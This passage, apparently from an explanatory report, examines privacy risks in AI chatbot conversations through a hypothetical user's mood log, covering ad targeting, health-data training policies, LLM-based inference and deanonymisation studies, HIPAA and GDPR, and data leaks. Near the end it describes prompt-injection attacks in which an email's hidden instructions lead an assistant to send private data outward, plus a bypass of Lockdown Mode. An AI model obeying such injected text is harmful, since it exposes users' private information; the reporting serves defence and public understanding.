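OpenAI also monitors use to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate draws on the user's stated age, the age of the account, typical times of use, patterns of use and the general topics discussed. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists these signals because the company doesn't show ads to minors. Even a user who never mentions her age gives OpenAI evidence of it each time she opens the app.

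### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had extended them to several other countries, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on Plus or Pro.

If Ruth is on the Free plan and asks for a week of cheap dinners, the ad system compares the topic and intent of that chat with what advertisers have supplied, including each ad's wording, the page it links to and the audience they want. When several ads fit, the system ranks them by factors such as relevance and the advertisers' bids, then places one below the reply, with a label. OpenAI gives the example of showing an ad for a meal kit or grocery delivery to someone searching for recipes.

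If ad personalisation is on, the system can also draw on a user's past chats, memory and the ads they have clicked or hidden. OpenAI's picture of the settings shows personalisation and "Past chats and memory" both switched on, so it is safer for users to assume they are on until they have checked. The company said personalised ads would not initially be available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

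Ruth has several ways to limit this:

- She can turn off "Past chats and memory", so that her older conversations no longer inform the ads.
- She can turn off personalisation altogether. She will still see ads, chosen from the current chat.
- She can delete her ads data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days.
- She can choose the ad-free version of the Free plan, which allows fewer messages and drops some tools, or pay for Plus or Pro.
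- She can use a temporary chat, which shows no ads.

Advertisers don't receive her conversations, memories or name. They get totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. But they can read any message she sends them through an ad.

OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 also allows it to receive information from advertisers, for example about purchases, to measure how well ads work. The same policy lets OpenAI share "limited information" with unnamed outside marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Users can refuse this sharing through the marketing privacy control in their account settings or through Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks sites not to sell or share data.

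This is compatible with the company's promise never to sell data to advertisers, but it means OpenAI could know both that Ruth writes about sleepless nights and that she bought a sleep aid from one of its advertisers. According to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), OpenAI updated the policy again on 10 September, so the April wording may already have changed.

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It gave users of the assistant no way to opt out, but the change did not initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive subjects to show ads.

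### When distress comes up in a chat about something else

OpenAI has its own rule that ads may not appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. The rule should keep ads away from Ruth's log, which is plainly about mood and medication.

It is harder to apply when she mentions her mood in passing. Suppose she asks for help with a monthly budget and adds that she shops online at three in the morning because she can't sleep and feels worthless. A person would notice her distress, but software that sorts chats by their main topic could file this one under personal finance. Financial companies may advertise on ChatGPT if they meet OpenAI's criteria, so she could then see an ad for a loan at a bad moment, even though nobody had targeted her distress.

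Conversations that mix health with other topics seem to be normal. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among early users of ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. Health questions tended to come up while people were doing something else, such as planning meals. OpenAI's software evidently recognised those conversations as health-related, which is reassuring, but the count can't include any that it missed.

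OpenAI's rule also concerns where an ad appears. On its help page about ads, OpenAI doesn't state whether a conversation about mental health can contribute to the "select signals" that shape ads in a later, unrelated chat. Meta's rule is better on this point because it covers use of the subject as well as ad placement, although Meta too must first recognise the subject. Ruth can keep past chats from shaping her ChatGPT ads by turning off "Past chats and memory" in the ad settings.

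### The promise about ChatGPT Health

OpenAI made its strongest promise about training when it introduced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Health was then a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory. The company wrote that conversations there "are not used to train our foundation models", the large general models behind its products. If someone brought up health in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving to Health for the extra protection.

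OpenAI's help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, extended the no-training promise to files and memories and also ruled out using them for ads. The page's answer about HIPAA was slightly weaker, because it said OpenAI did not train on this data "by default".

On 23 July OpenAI opened the feature to more American users and let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any chat. Because there was no longer a separate space to protect, its promise now applied to the connected data. OpenAI said it would not use medical records and Apple Health data that users had connected, or conversations that used them, for training or ad targeting, whatever the user's training setting. Health conversations that used no connected data now followed that setting, even if the user had started them from the Health page.

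The current version is OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November. OpenAI still doesn't train its foundation models on the synced records. But depending on the user's settings, it may now use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models.

| Date | Connected records | Conversations that use them | Other health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
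| 7 January 2026 | No training | No training | No training inside the Health space; ordinary setting elsewhere |
| 23 July 2026 | No training | No training, whatever the setting | Ordinary setting |
| 19 November 2026 | No training | Ordinary setting | Ordinary setting |

If Ruth connected Apple Health and asked ChatGPT whether her mood follows her sleep, it might list her worst nights and the hours she slept on each. The synced file would not be used for training, but the reply, which repeats figures from it, could be.

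The November notice also excludes less from ad targeting. In July, OpenAI excluded both the records and the conversations that used them, but now it mentions only the synced data. It doesn't announce that it will use those conversations to target ads, and it still doesn't allow ads near health topics.

OpenAI says it made the change "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant", which is plausible. Doctors can write test questions, and more than 260 have advised the company on health answers, but real conversations show which explanations confuse people and which details the model overlooks. Users can still opt out by turning off model improvement, and OpenAI published the change in a short notice that is easier to read than most privacy policies.

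Still, since November a user has had to know about a setting to get the protection she had by default in July. Many people never change a default, so the new rule will probably bring in conversations from people who would have refused if OpenAI had asked them when they connected their records. The notice also contains no separate rule for conversations held under the earlier promises.

When ChatGPT Health was new, Smalley reported for The Record Sara Geoghegan's warning that OpenAI could rewrite its terms. OpenAI did so less than eleven months later, with the November change. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February, compared its move into advertising with Facebook's early decisions and expected commercial pressure to push it further, according to PPC Land. OpenAI also reserves the right to update the November notice, and says it "may" send users an email or a notification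 if it makes material changes.

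## Can a conversation be traced back to the person who wrote it?

OpenAI tries to remove the details that identify Ruth before reviewers see her chats. From the remaining text, software can still infer facts she never typed, and in some cases someone can work out who she is. Inferring facts is now cheap and often accurate. Identifying the writer is harder, and usually takes either unusual details that also appear somewhere public or a reader who already knows them.

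### What software can infer from one conversation

To test properly whether personal details can be inferred from a conversation, researchers need to know the real details of the person who wrote it, and they rarely do. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* by generating conversations for people whose details they already had. They took 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, with 80 people at each of three levels of psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The researchers, who included a licensed psychotherapist, told Claude to write briefly, treat personal information as private and stay vague about anything too sensitive. The simulated users sent about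 12 messages each.

GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to fill in 21 attributes, including age, occupation, diagnoses and counselling history, with up to three ranked guesses for each. In an average conversation it found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21, or 43%. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it recovered about 33% of the profile (0.43 × 0.765). Counting a correct answer anywhere in the three guesses raises accuracy to 94.3% and the share recovered to 41%. The first-guess figures are fairer because the distress scale, for example, has only three levels, so three guesses will nearly always include the right answer.

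Wang and colleagues also calculated an "expected exposure" for each attribute, which is the chance that a conversation contains evidence of it and that the model reads the evidence correctly:

expected exposure = disclosure rate × accuracy

An attribute counts as disclosed if the model found enough to make a guess, whether or not the user stated it outright. GPT-5.4 guessed at current or past mental health conditions in 234 of the 240 conversations (a disclosure rate of 0.975), and its first guess was right in 94.9% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected exposure of about 0.925, or about 222 of the 240 conversations. For medication, the expected exposure was only about 0.04 (0.05 × 0.833), because the model made a guess in just 12 conversations. That average understates the risk for a user who types her dose every night.

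These results depend on how the made-up users behaved, which differed somewhat from how real people behave. When Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on transcripts of real counselling sessions, they found that clients also disclosed about nine attributes each, but different ones. Claude's characters revealed how depressed they were about three times as often as the clients did, and revealed their age and sex much less often. The last column of the table, which isn't from the study, is a rough correction that combines the model's accuracy with the real clients' disclosure rate.

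| Attribute | Disclosed by made-up users | Disclosed by real clients | First guess correct | Exposure in the study | Exposure at the real clients' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% | 94.9% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% | 72.8% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 25.9% | 64.8% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% | 86.7% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
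| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.86 |

If chatbot users talk like counselling clients, the study overstates how much a model can infer about their illness and understates how much it can infer about who they are. But they may talk differently, because a counsellor asks questions that a chatbot may not, and the transcripts came with no profiles to check the guesses against. The correction also assumes that GPT-5.4 would guess as accurately about real people as it did about characters played by another model, and it may do worse.

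Short conversations revealed nearly as much as long ones, and people in serious distress were no more exposed than people in mild distress. But the study covered only single conversations, and Ruth has three months of entries.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories and state their age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed every message in which their software detected a direct statement about demographics, such as "as a single mother", and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download.

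Llama's guesses had F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed people. The first 5% of a user's history already contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

Llama tended to label people who wrote about technical subjects as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It labelled half the women as men, got the country wrong for about half the Pakistani users, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A wrong inference can also do harm, for instance if an advertiser or insurer acts on it, and the person may never find out.

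A model could reasonably infer from Ruth's usual line that she has a job with deadlines, reports to a man, sleeps badly and is being treated for depression. But that description fits a very large number of people.

### From a description to a name

A combination of ordinary facts can identify a person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, date of birth and gender. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia.

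That kind of tracing used to take a skilled person many hours, which protected most people most of the time. AI agents have made it much easier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of the AOL search histories to a Gemini agent with web access. In ten cases, it proposed an identity that the researchers could support with public evidence. In one of these, no single search identified the person, but searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and a few particular venues together fitted only one person. Identifying someone this way also links them to any searches in their history about illness, debt or family trouble.

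Ko and colleagues chose those 40 histories because the same places, jobs or unusual interests kept coming up in them, so the result of ten out of 40 can't be generalized to the average user. But AOL histories, like mood logs, grow a line at a time, and the people who write them never expect anyone to read them as a whole.

The most detailed study of the method is by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, from February. They divide the work into four stages:

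1. Extract. A language model reads someone's anonymous posts and lists the traits that could help to identify them, such as a city, a profession or a hobby.
2. Search. Software turns the list into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the known profiles whose numbers are closest.
3. Reason. A stronger model compares the anonymous person with the shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
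4. Calibrate. The system scores its confidence in each match and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong names but also fewer right ones.

Before building this pipeline, the researchers tried just giving a web-searching agent a summary of each person. They used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and usernames first. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

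The four-stage version then searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of the owners, while an older technique that didn't use language models found 0.1%.

People who reveal more are easier to find. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets. With 90% of proposed matches correct, they matched 3% of users whose sets had only one film in common and 48% of those whose sets shared ten or more.

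### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

The Hacker News users had already made their names public, so a better test of supposedly anonymous text comes from 1,250 interviews about using AI at work. Anthropic published them in December 2025 after redacting some details. The participants included 125 scientists.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out the 24 scientists whose interviews seemed to describe published research and had an AI agent search for the publications. The agent found the right one for six of them. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. A description of an unusual method, its results and the size of the team was enough to find a publication, even without a name in the transcript.

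Li told Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer's script for the general workforce group included a promise that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Participants could easily have taken that to mean they would be anonymous.

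Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. They had to check the matches by hand, without a list of real names, so the count is uncertain.

The nine matches are 27% of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, but only 7% of all 125 scientists. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later tried all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in ordinary jobs, and reported 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate was higher among the scientists than in the other groups. They accepted a match only if the same person turned up in at least three of four separate runs, which filters out lucky guesses but can't prove that a match is right.

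To get firm answers, Wen and Li then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The best models named the person behind just under half of the interviews. Professors were the easiest to find, because universities publish their research interests and papers, and actors were among the hardest, because large casts share the same credits.

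Wen and Li also tested the usual remedy, software that masks names, places and organisations. They applied it to 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. The software had changed less than half of one percent of the text, since most of what identified people was ordinary wording, such as a job described alongside a project and the years it took. Wen and Li don't offer any of these figures as an estimate for the general population, and the figures shouldn't be read that way.

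### How far these numbers apply to Ruth

A log can be matched to a person only if details in it also appear somewhere else. The scientists had published papers about the same projects, and the Hacker News users had LinkedIn pages listing the same employers. Ruth's mood scores and sleepless nights appear nowhere else. She would be easier to identify if she also used the chat to draft a conference talk or describe an unusual job, and people who move from work to personal matters often do so in one conversation.

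Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test subjects were probably easier to identify than most people, since people who link to their own names may not care much about anonymity. Most of their tests also made identification easier because every anonymous person had a true match in the pool. In a real collection of chats, most people might have no match, and any name the system proposed for them would be wrong.

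To see the effect, take the rates from the Hacker News test. The agent named 67% of people correctly and 7% incorrectly. The test included nobody who was impossible to find, so it gives no rate of false matches for such people. Suppose that rate is 5%. Now imagine running the agent on 10,000 anonymous logs, of which only 1%, or 100, belong to people it could find:

- Of the 100 who can be found, it names 67 correctly and 7 incorrectly.
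- Of the other 9,900, it wrongly names 5%, which is 495 people.
- It has proposed 569 names, and 67 of them are right, so its precision is 67 ÷ 569 ≈ 12%.

The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures.

| Share of the 10,000 people who can be found | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,686 | 740 | 90% |
| 50% | 3,343 | 620 | 84% |
| 10% | 669 | 524 | 56% |
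| 1% | 67 | 502 | 12% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, in which π is the share of people who have a true match:

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Among people who can be found, TPR is the rate of correct names and FMR is the rate of wrong names. FPIR is the rate of wrong names among people who can't be found. As π shrinks, the last term outweighs the others.

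An attacker can respond by accepting only the matches the system is most confident about. When Lermen and colleagues did this with the histories of Reddit users, their system still found about 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% of its matches correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. They split each person's history in two for this test, so the halves were more alike than two separate accounts would be. A patient attacker with a large collection of conversations could probably still name a few people reliably, most likely those with distinctive jobs or lives.

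Tracing a conversation to the wrong person is also a problem. If someone attached Ruth's log to another woman with a similar job, that woman would have a record of depression that isn't hers and might struggle to disprove it.

### Readers who have something to compare it with

The company that runs the chatbot could trace Ruth's entries back to her much more easily than a stranger could. It may hold both her named account and a copy of her entries with identifying details removed. While both exist, a simple text search could connect them, because she has typed nearly the same line 90 times.

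Switching to an anonymous service might not stop a chatbot company from linking your conversations to you. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that pass messages to the company without the sender's name or internet address, though the company still sees the text. The researchers took real conversations, treated the older ones as belonging to known accounts, and tried to match the most recent ones to those accounts by wording and subject matter.

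Researchers linked at least one later conversation to the right person for up to about 10% of users in WildChat, a large collection of general ChatGPT-style conversations. For programmers working with coding assistants, the figure was between 50% and 75%, though that group contained only about 30 people with earlier accounts. Both results are at a false acceptance rate of 10%, meaning the method also linked one in ten people with no earlier account to a stranger. Software that rewrote the messages in a neutral style, or removed names and catchphrases, hardly changed the results.

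For general users, the method does much better than chance, which would link 1% at most, but a link is poor evidence against any one person. If 1,000 people switched to an anonymous service and half of them had earlier accounts, the method would correctly link up to 50 people and wrongly link about 50. A company could more easily use such links to choose advertisements, where mistakes do little harm, than to accuse someone of wrongdoing.

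People who know Ruth don't need software to identify her. Her manager knows which deadlines he moved and when. If he saw a log with dates but no name, "he moved my deadline again" might be enough for him to recognize her, and he would learn about her medication from the rest of the log. Studies of web-searching agents don't measure this risk, which is probably larger for her than the risk from a stranger.

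### When the law treats a log as anonymous

American and European law both relax their rules once data no longer identifies anyone, but they use different tests for this. HIPAA usually doesn't apply to Ruth's consumer account, but it would apply to a clinic's version of her log, and it gives the clinic two ways to de-identify her records.

One method is a checklist called Safe Harbor. The clinic must remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to her relatives, employers and household members. They include names, phone numbers, email and internet addresses, account and device numbers, most places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

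Under the other route, called Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small", and must document why. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "very small". The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain.

Deleting only Ruth's name would not satisfy the checklist, because the file would still contain her account number and the date of each entry. Once the clinic removed those, a typical entry would read "4/10, five hours, 100 mg, he moved my deadline again" with only a year beside it, and it would probably pass. The clinic would also have to remove her employer's name wherever she had typed it, but it could keep her psychiatrist's, since guidance from the US health department says the list doesn't cover providers' names. If she had described herself as the head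 of a named university, the last item on the list would cover that. A less obvious combination, such as an unusual speciality and a rare hobby, could easily be missed.

Under the guidance, an organisation that knows about re-identification studies like those by Lermen and colleagues does not, for that reason alone, have "actual knowledge" that someone could identify its patients. The checklist therefore has almost the same effect as before, although an attempt at re-identification now costs only a few dollars. An expert would have to take the new tools into account, so Expert Determination is the more demanding route for long free text like Ruth's.

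The GDPR covers any information relating to a person who can be identified by means that the holder or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. It has no checklist for deciding this, but the relevant factors include the cost, the time required and the available technology. A log that was anonymous ten years ago may therefore no longer be anonymous if an AI agent can now do for $4 what once took an investigator several hours.

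The GDPR distinguishes anonymous data, which it doesn't cover, from pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the name and somebody keeps the key. The main issue in *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025, was whether pseudonymous data is personal data for a recipient without the key.

The case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected that the board had not told the commenters about Deloitte. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU bodies, but it defines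 personal data as the GDPR does.

The court made three points that bear on a mood log:

- A personal opinion is information about the person who holds it, so a comment doesn't stop relating to its author because it concerns something else.
- Coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, it may be anonymous in that recipient's hands.
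- The organisation that collects the data must judge its duty to inform people from its own position. The board held the key, so it should have told the commenters about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could or couldn't work out.

Suppose Ruth lives in Ireland and OpenAI holds a copy of her log without her name. While her account still contains the original chat, OpenAI could easily match the two, so the copy is probably still personal data for OpenAI. For a contractor who sees one nameless entry and cannot look up the rest, the data may be anonymous. That is harder to argue if the contractor also sees a summary of her memories that mentions where she lives. Either way, OpenAI would have to tell her that it passes her messages to contractors.

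If Ruth later deletes the chat and every other trace of the log, OpenAI can no longer easily match the stripped copy to her, and that copy could become anonymous. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the company might still link it to her other conversations in some cases. Lawyers could disagree about whether a method with that many errors counts as a means "reasonably likely" to be used.

HIPAA is more lenient on this point. It lets a clinic keep a code for re-identifying the record later, as long as the clinic doesn't derive the code from the patient's details or share the key. The same stripped log could therefore be de-identified for an American clinic and still be personal data for an Irish one. Under either law, removing Ruth's name also leaves text from which a model can infer things about her, such as her diagnosis.

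### Disguising the story

Psychiatrists have long known that a patient's story can be recognisable without a name, and they change details when they publish case reports. Lim and Kim (2026) tried to automate this in *Anonpsy*. Their system uses a language model to turn a case history into a diagram of symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and events, with links showing what caused what and when. It then alters details that could identify the patient, such as age and the circumstances in which a symptom appeared, while keeping the order of events and the links between them, and writes a new story from the altered diagram. The language model runs on the researchers' own computer, so a hospital could use the system without sending records to an outside company.

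Lim and Kim tested a diagram-based method of disguising case histories on 90 cases from a psychiatric textbook. They compared it with a simpler method, in which the same model rewrote each case directly under careful instructions. Five psychiatrists read ten of the original cases alongside both disguised versions and rated how easily an informed insider could recognise the patient, from 1 (no real risk) to 5. The diagram-based versions averaged 1.54 and the direct rewrites 2.80. In 41 of 50 comparisons, the psychiatrists judged the direct rewrite closer to the original.

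On ten other cases, the psychiatrists judged whether each story still fitted the patient's diagnosis. They said yes in 45 of 50 ratings (90%) for the diagram-based versions, and in 48 of 50 (96%) each for the originals and the direct rewrites. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test that small could easily miss a modest loss of clinical accuracy. When Lim and Kim changed the events in chronological order instead of working backwards, GPT-5 accepted the original diagnosis noticeably less often. The clinical meaning of a disguised story can evidently depend on technical choices that a reader would never see.

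Rare conditions are harder to disguise. Two of the psychiatrists gave one altered story a risk score of 3 because the patient had Lyme disease, and doctors tend to remember such patients by their diagnosis. The system couldn't change the disease without spoiling the case.

If Ruth's log were disguised in the same way, an entry might read "4/10, five hours, 100 mg, the landlord put off the repairs again". It would keep the pattern of a poor night and a repeated disappointment, and her manager would no longer recognise himself. But it would hide that her trouble is at work, which a researcher studying workplace stress would need to know, and a clinician treating Ruth couldn't rely on it.

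Nobody has shown that the method works on writing like hers, either. The textbook cases are complete, well-organised stories, while a mood log consists almost entirely of very short or fragmented notes. Lim and Kim warn that such notes may not contain enough context for their system to build a reliable diagram.

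## How do conversations leak, and what would stop it?

If a chat log leaks without a name, a stranger has to work out who wrote it, but a log leaked from Ruth's account may include her email address. Many of the chatbot leaks since 2025 took little skill to cause or exploit. For example, a developer left a database open, or users pressed a button that did more than they thought. A protection against one cause often doesn't prevent leaks from another.

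### Databases left open

In January 2026 an independent security researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read 300 million messages, including questions about suicide, from more than 25 million users of the chatbot app Chat & Ask AI. The app's database held each user's complete history with the time of every chat, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*.

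The app stored its data with Google Firebase, a service for mobile developers, and its access rules let almost anyone register as an authorised user. Harry told Codeway, the company behind the app, on 20 January, and Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Codeway fixed all its apps within hours. The database may have been open for a long time before that, and it is hard to tell whether anyone else copied it. Harry also tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103.

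Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper", an app that keeps its own copy of users' messages and passes them to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's retention rules wouldn't apply to the wrapper's copy, though someone who typed in a mood log and got an answer from a ChatGPT model could reasonably assume that OpenAI was looking after the log.

Companies that build their own models also leave databases unprotected. In January 2025 the security company Wiz looked for security weaknesses at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and within minutes found a database that required no password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chats in plain text. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it.

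In the latest case, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files belonging to 302.ai, a platform that offers access to many AI models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, and nobody has confirmed any malicious access.

### Shared chats that turned up in Google

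Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web page. Anyone with the address can open that page, though people tend to think of sharing as sending the chat to a friend.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's share window had a checkbox that made a chat "discoverable" by search engines. Users had to tick it, and there was a disclaimer, but Google indexed more than 4,500 conversations, according to Fortune (2025). A later count put the number near 100,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* noted that the chats included disclosures about mental health. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Its security chief said the feature "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*).

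Three weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Some were about medical and psychological problems.

The same thing happened to Claude in late July 2026, for the second year running. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports that Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared conversations, some containing names and addresses. Small apps that people had built with Claude appeared too. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, mentions an AI therapy app and a dashboard that seemed to analyse medical bills.

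Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no list of shared chats, that nobody can guess the addresses, and that sharing a conversation makes it public. Google usually finds a page by following a link to it, so presumably people had posted some of these links on forums or social media. The search phrase soon stopped working, but Nolan found that many of the links still opened for anyone who had them. Anthropic described the feature accurately, but three companies have now had this problem with similar share buttons, so it seems fair to blame the design at least as much as the users.

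### A public feed that people took for a private chat

Meta's AI app launched in 2025 with a "Discover" feed, a public stream of people's conversations with the assistant. By June journalists were finding exchanges there that users can't have meant to publish. CPO Magazine described material for a court case that named the participants, and audio that seemed to include children's voices. Readers could sometimes click through to the poster's profile.

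Users had to choose to post, but the app did little to show them that they were doing so. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation complained in *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, that the app had no clear icon or familiar signal for a public post. Meta added a warning screen that people had to pass before posting. The Mozilla Foundation said the screen had disappeared by 3 July, and its petition asked Meta to make it permanent.

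### A break-in at a supplier

On 9 November 2025 the analytics company Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had got into its systems and exported data. OpenAI had used Mixpanel to measure visits to the website where developers manage their access to its models. Mixpanel sent OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

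The stolen data could include names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers, but not chats or passwords. OpenAI first wrote that the incident affected users of its developer service, then clarified in December that it also affected some ChatGPT users, namely those who had sent a help request or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

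A stolen list of names and addresses can still lead to a leaked conversation. A thief who knows that Ruth has an OpenAI account can send her a fake login page, and if she enters her password, the thief can use it to read her whole chat log. This is why OpenAI warned people in its notice about fake messages and recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app.

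Another attack in 2026 reached OpenAI through outside software that its developers used. It affected the digital keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps, as the company explains in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*. Phones and computers check these signatures to confirm that an app is genuine, so a thief with the keys might be able to pass off a malicious app as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update by 12 June.

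### Stolen logins and borrowed phones

The best-documented thefts of ChatGPT accounts are a few years old. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported finding saved ChatGPT logins from more than 101,000 infected devices in data that criminals were trading. OpenAI said ordinary malware on people's own devices had stolen the logins, along with every other password it could find. Nobody published a count of how many buyers logged in and read the chats.

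A more recent flaw required no password. In October 2026, *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) showed that opening a malicious shared ChatGPT conversation could let an attacker act as the person who opened it. Goyal describes a demonstration rather than a known crime. His team at the security company Parameter listed the victim's conversations and copied one that the victim had never shared. Multi-factor authentication wouldn't have helped, because the victim had already signed in. OpenAI gave the report a high priority and fixed the flaw on 26 October.

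Borrowed phones probably cause more exposure than any of this, but they leave almost no evidence. If Ruth's partner picks up her unlocked phone and reads three months of entries, the partner knows whose they are, and no company or researcher records the breach.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Assistants can now read a user's email, files and calendar, which has created a newer kind of leak called prompt injection. Suppose Ruth connects her inbox and asks ChatGPT to find the messages from her pharmacy. One message is from a stranger and contains text that reads like an instruction to the assistant. The model receives both her request and the stranger's message as text, and can't always tell which to follow. If it can also contact outside websites, it may send private information to one.

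In 2025 researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated this with Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that writes long reports and can search a user's inbox. An attacker only had to send an email, and the user didn't need to click anything, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. OpenAI fixed the flaw.

OpenAI then introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to stop data from leaking this way. It began reaching personal accounts on 4 June 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). With it on, ChatGPT searches only saved copies of web pages, and Deep Research and agent mode (in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself) stop working. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services where that conflicts with its protections. OpenAI's help page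 *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, and that the setting doesn't guarantee data won't leak.

The security company Check Point soon found that an attacker could have used a feature for previewing web pages inside a chat to get around Lockdown Mode's restrictions and take chat messages. OpenAI fixed this on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Lockdown Mode still removes most of the known routes for such theft, but someone with a mood log would be better protected by not connecting her inbox.

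### What happened when therapy notes leaked

None of these chatbot leaks is known to have led to blackmail. The theft of records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company with 25 centres, shows what such blackmail could look like.

Intruders first got into Vastaamo's patient database in November 2018, and its security flaws remained until March 2019. The company had not encrypted the records, and the system's most powerful account had no password. The files contained patients' names, home addresses and identity numbers, along with therapists' notes from each session.

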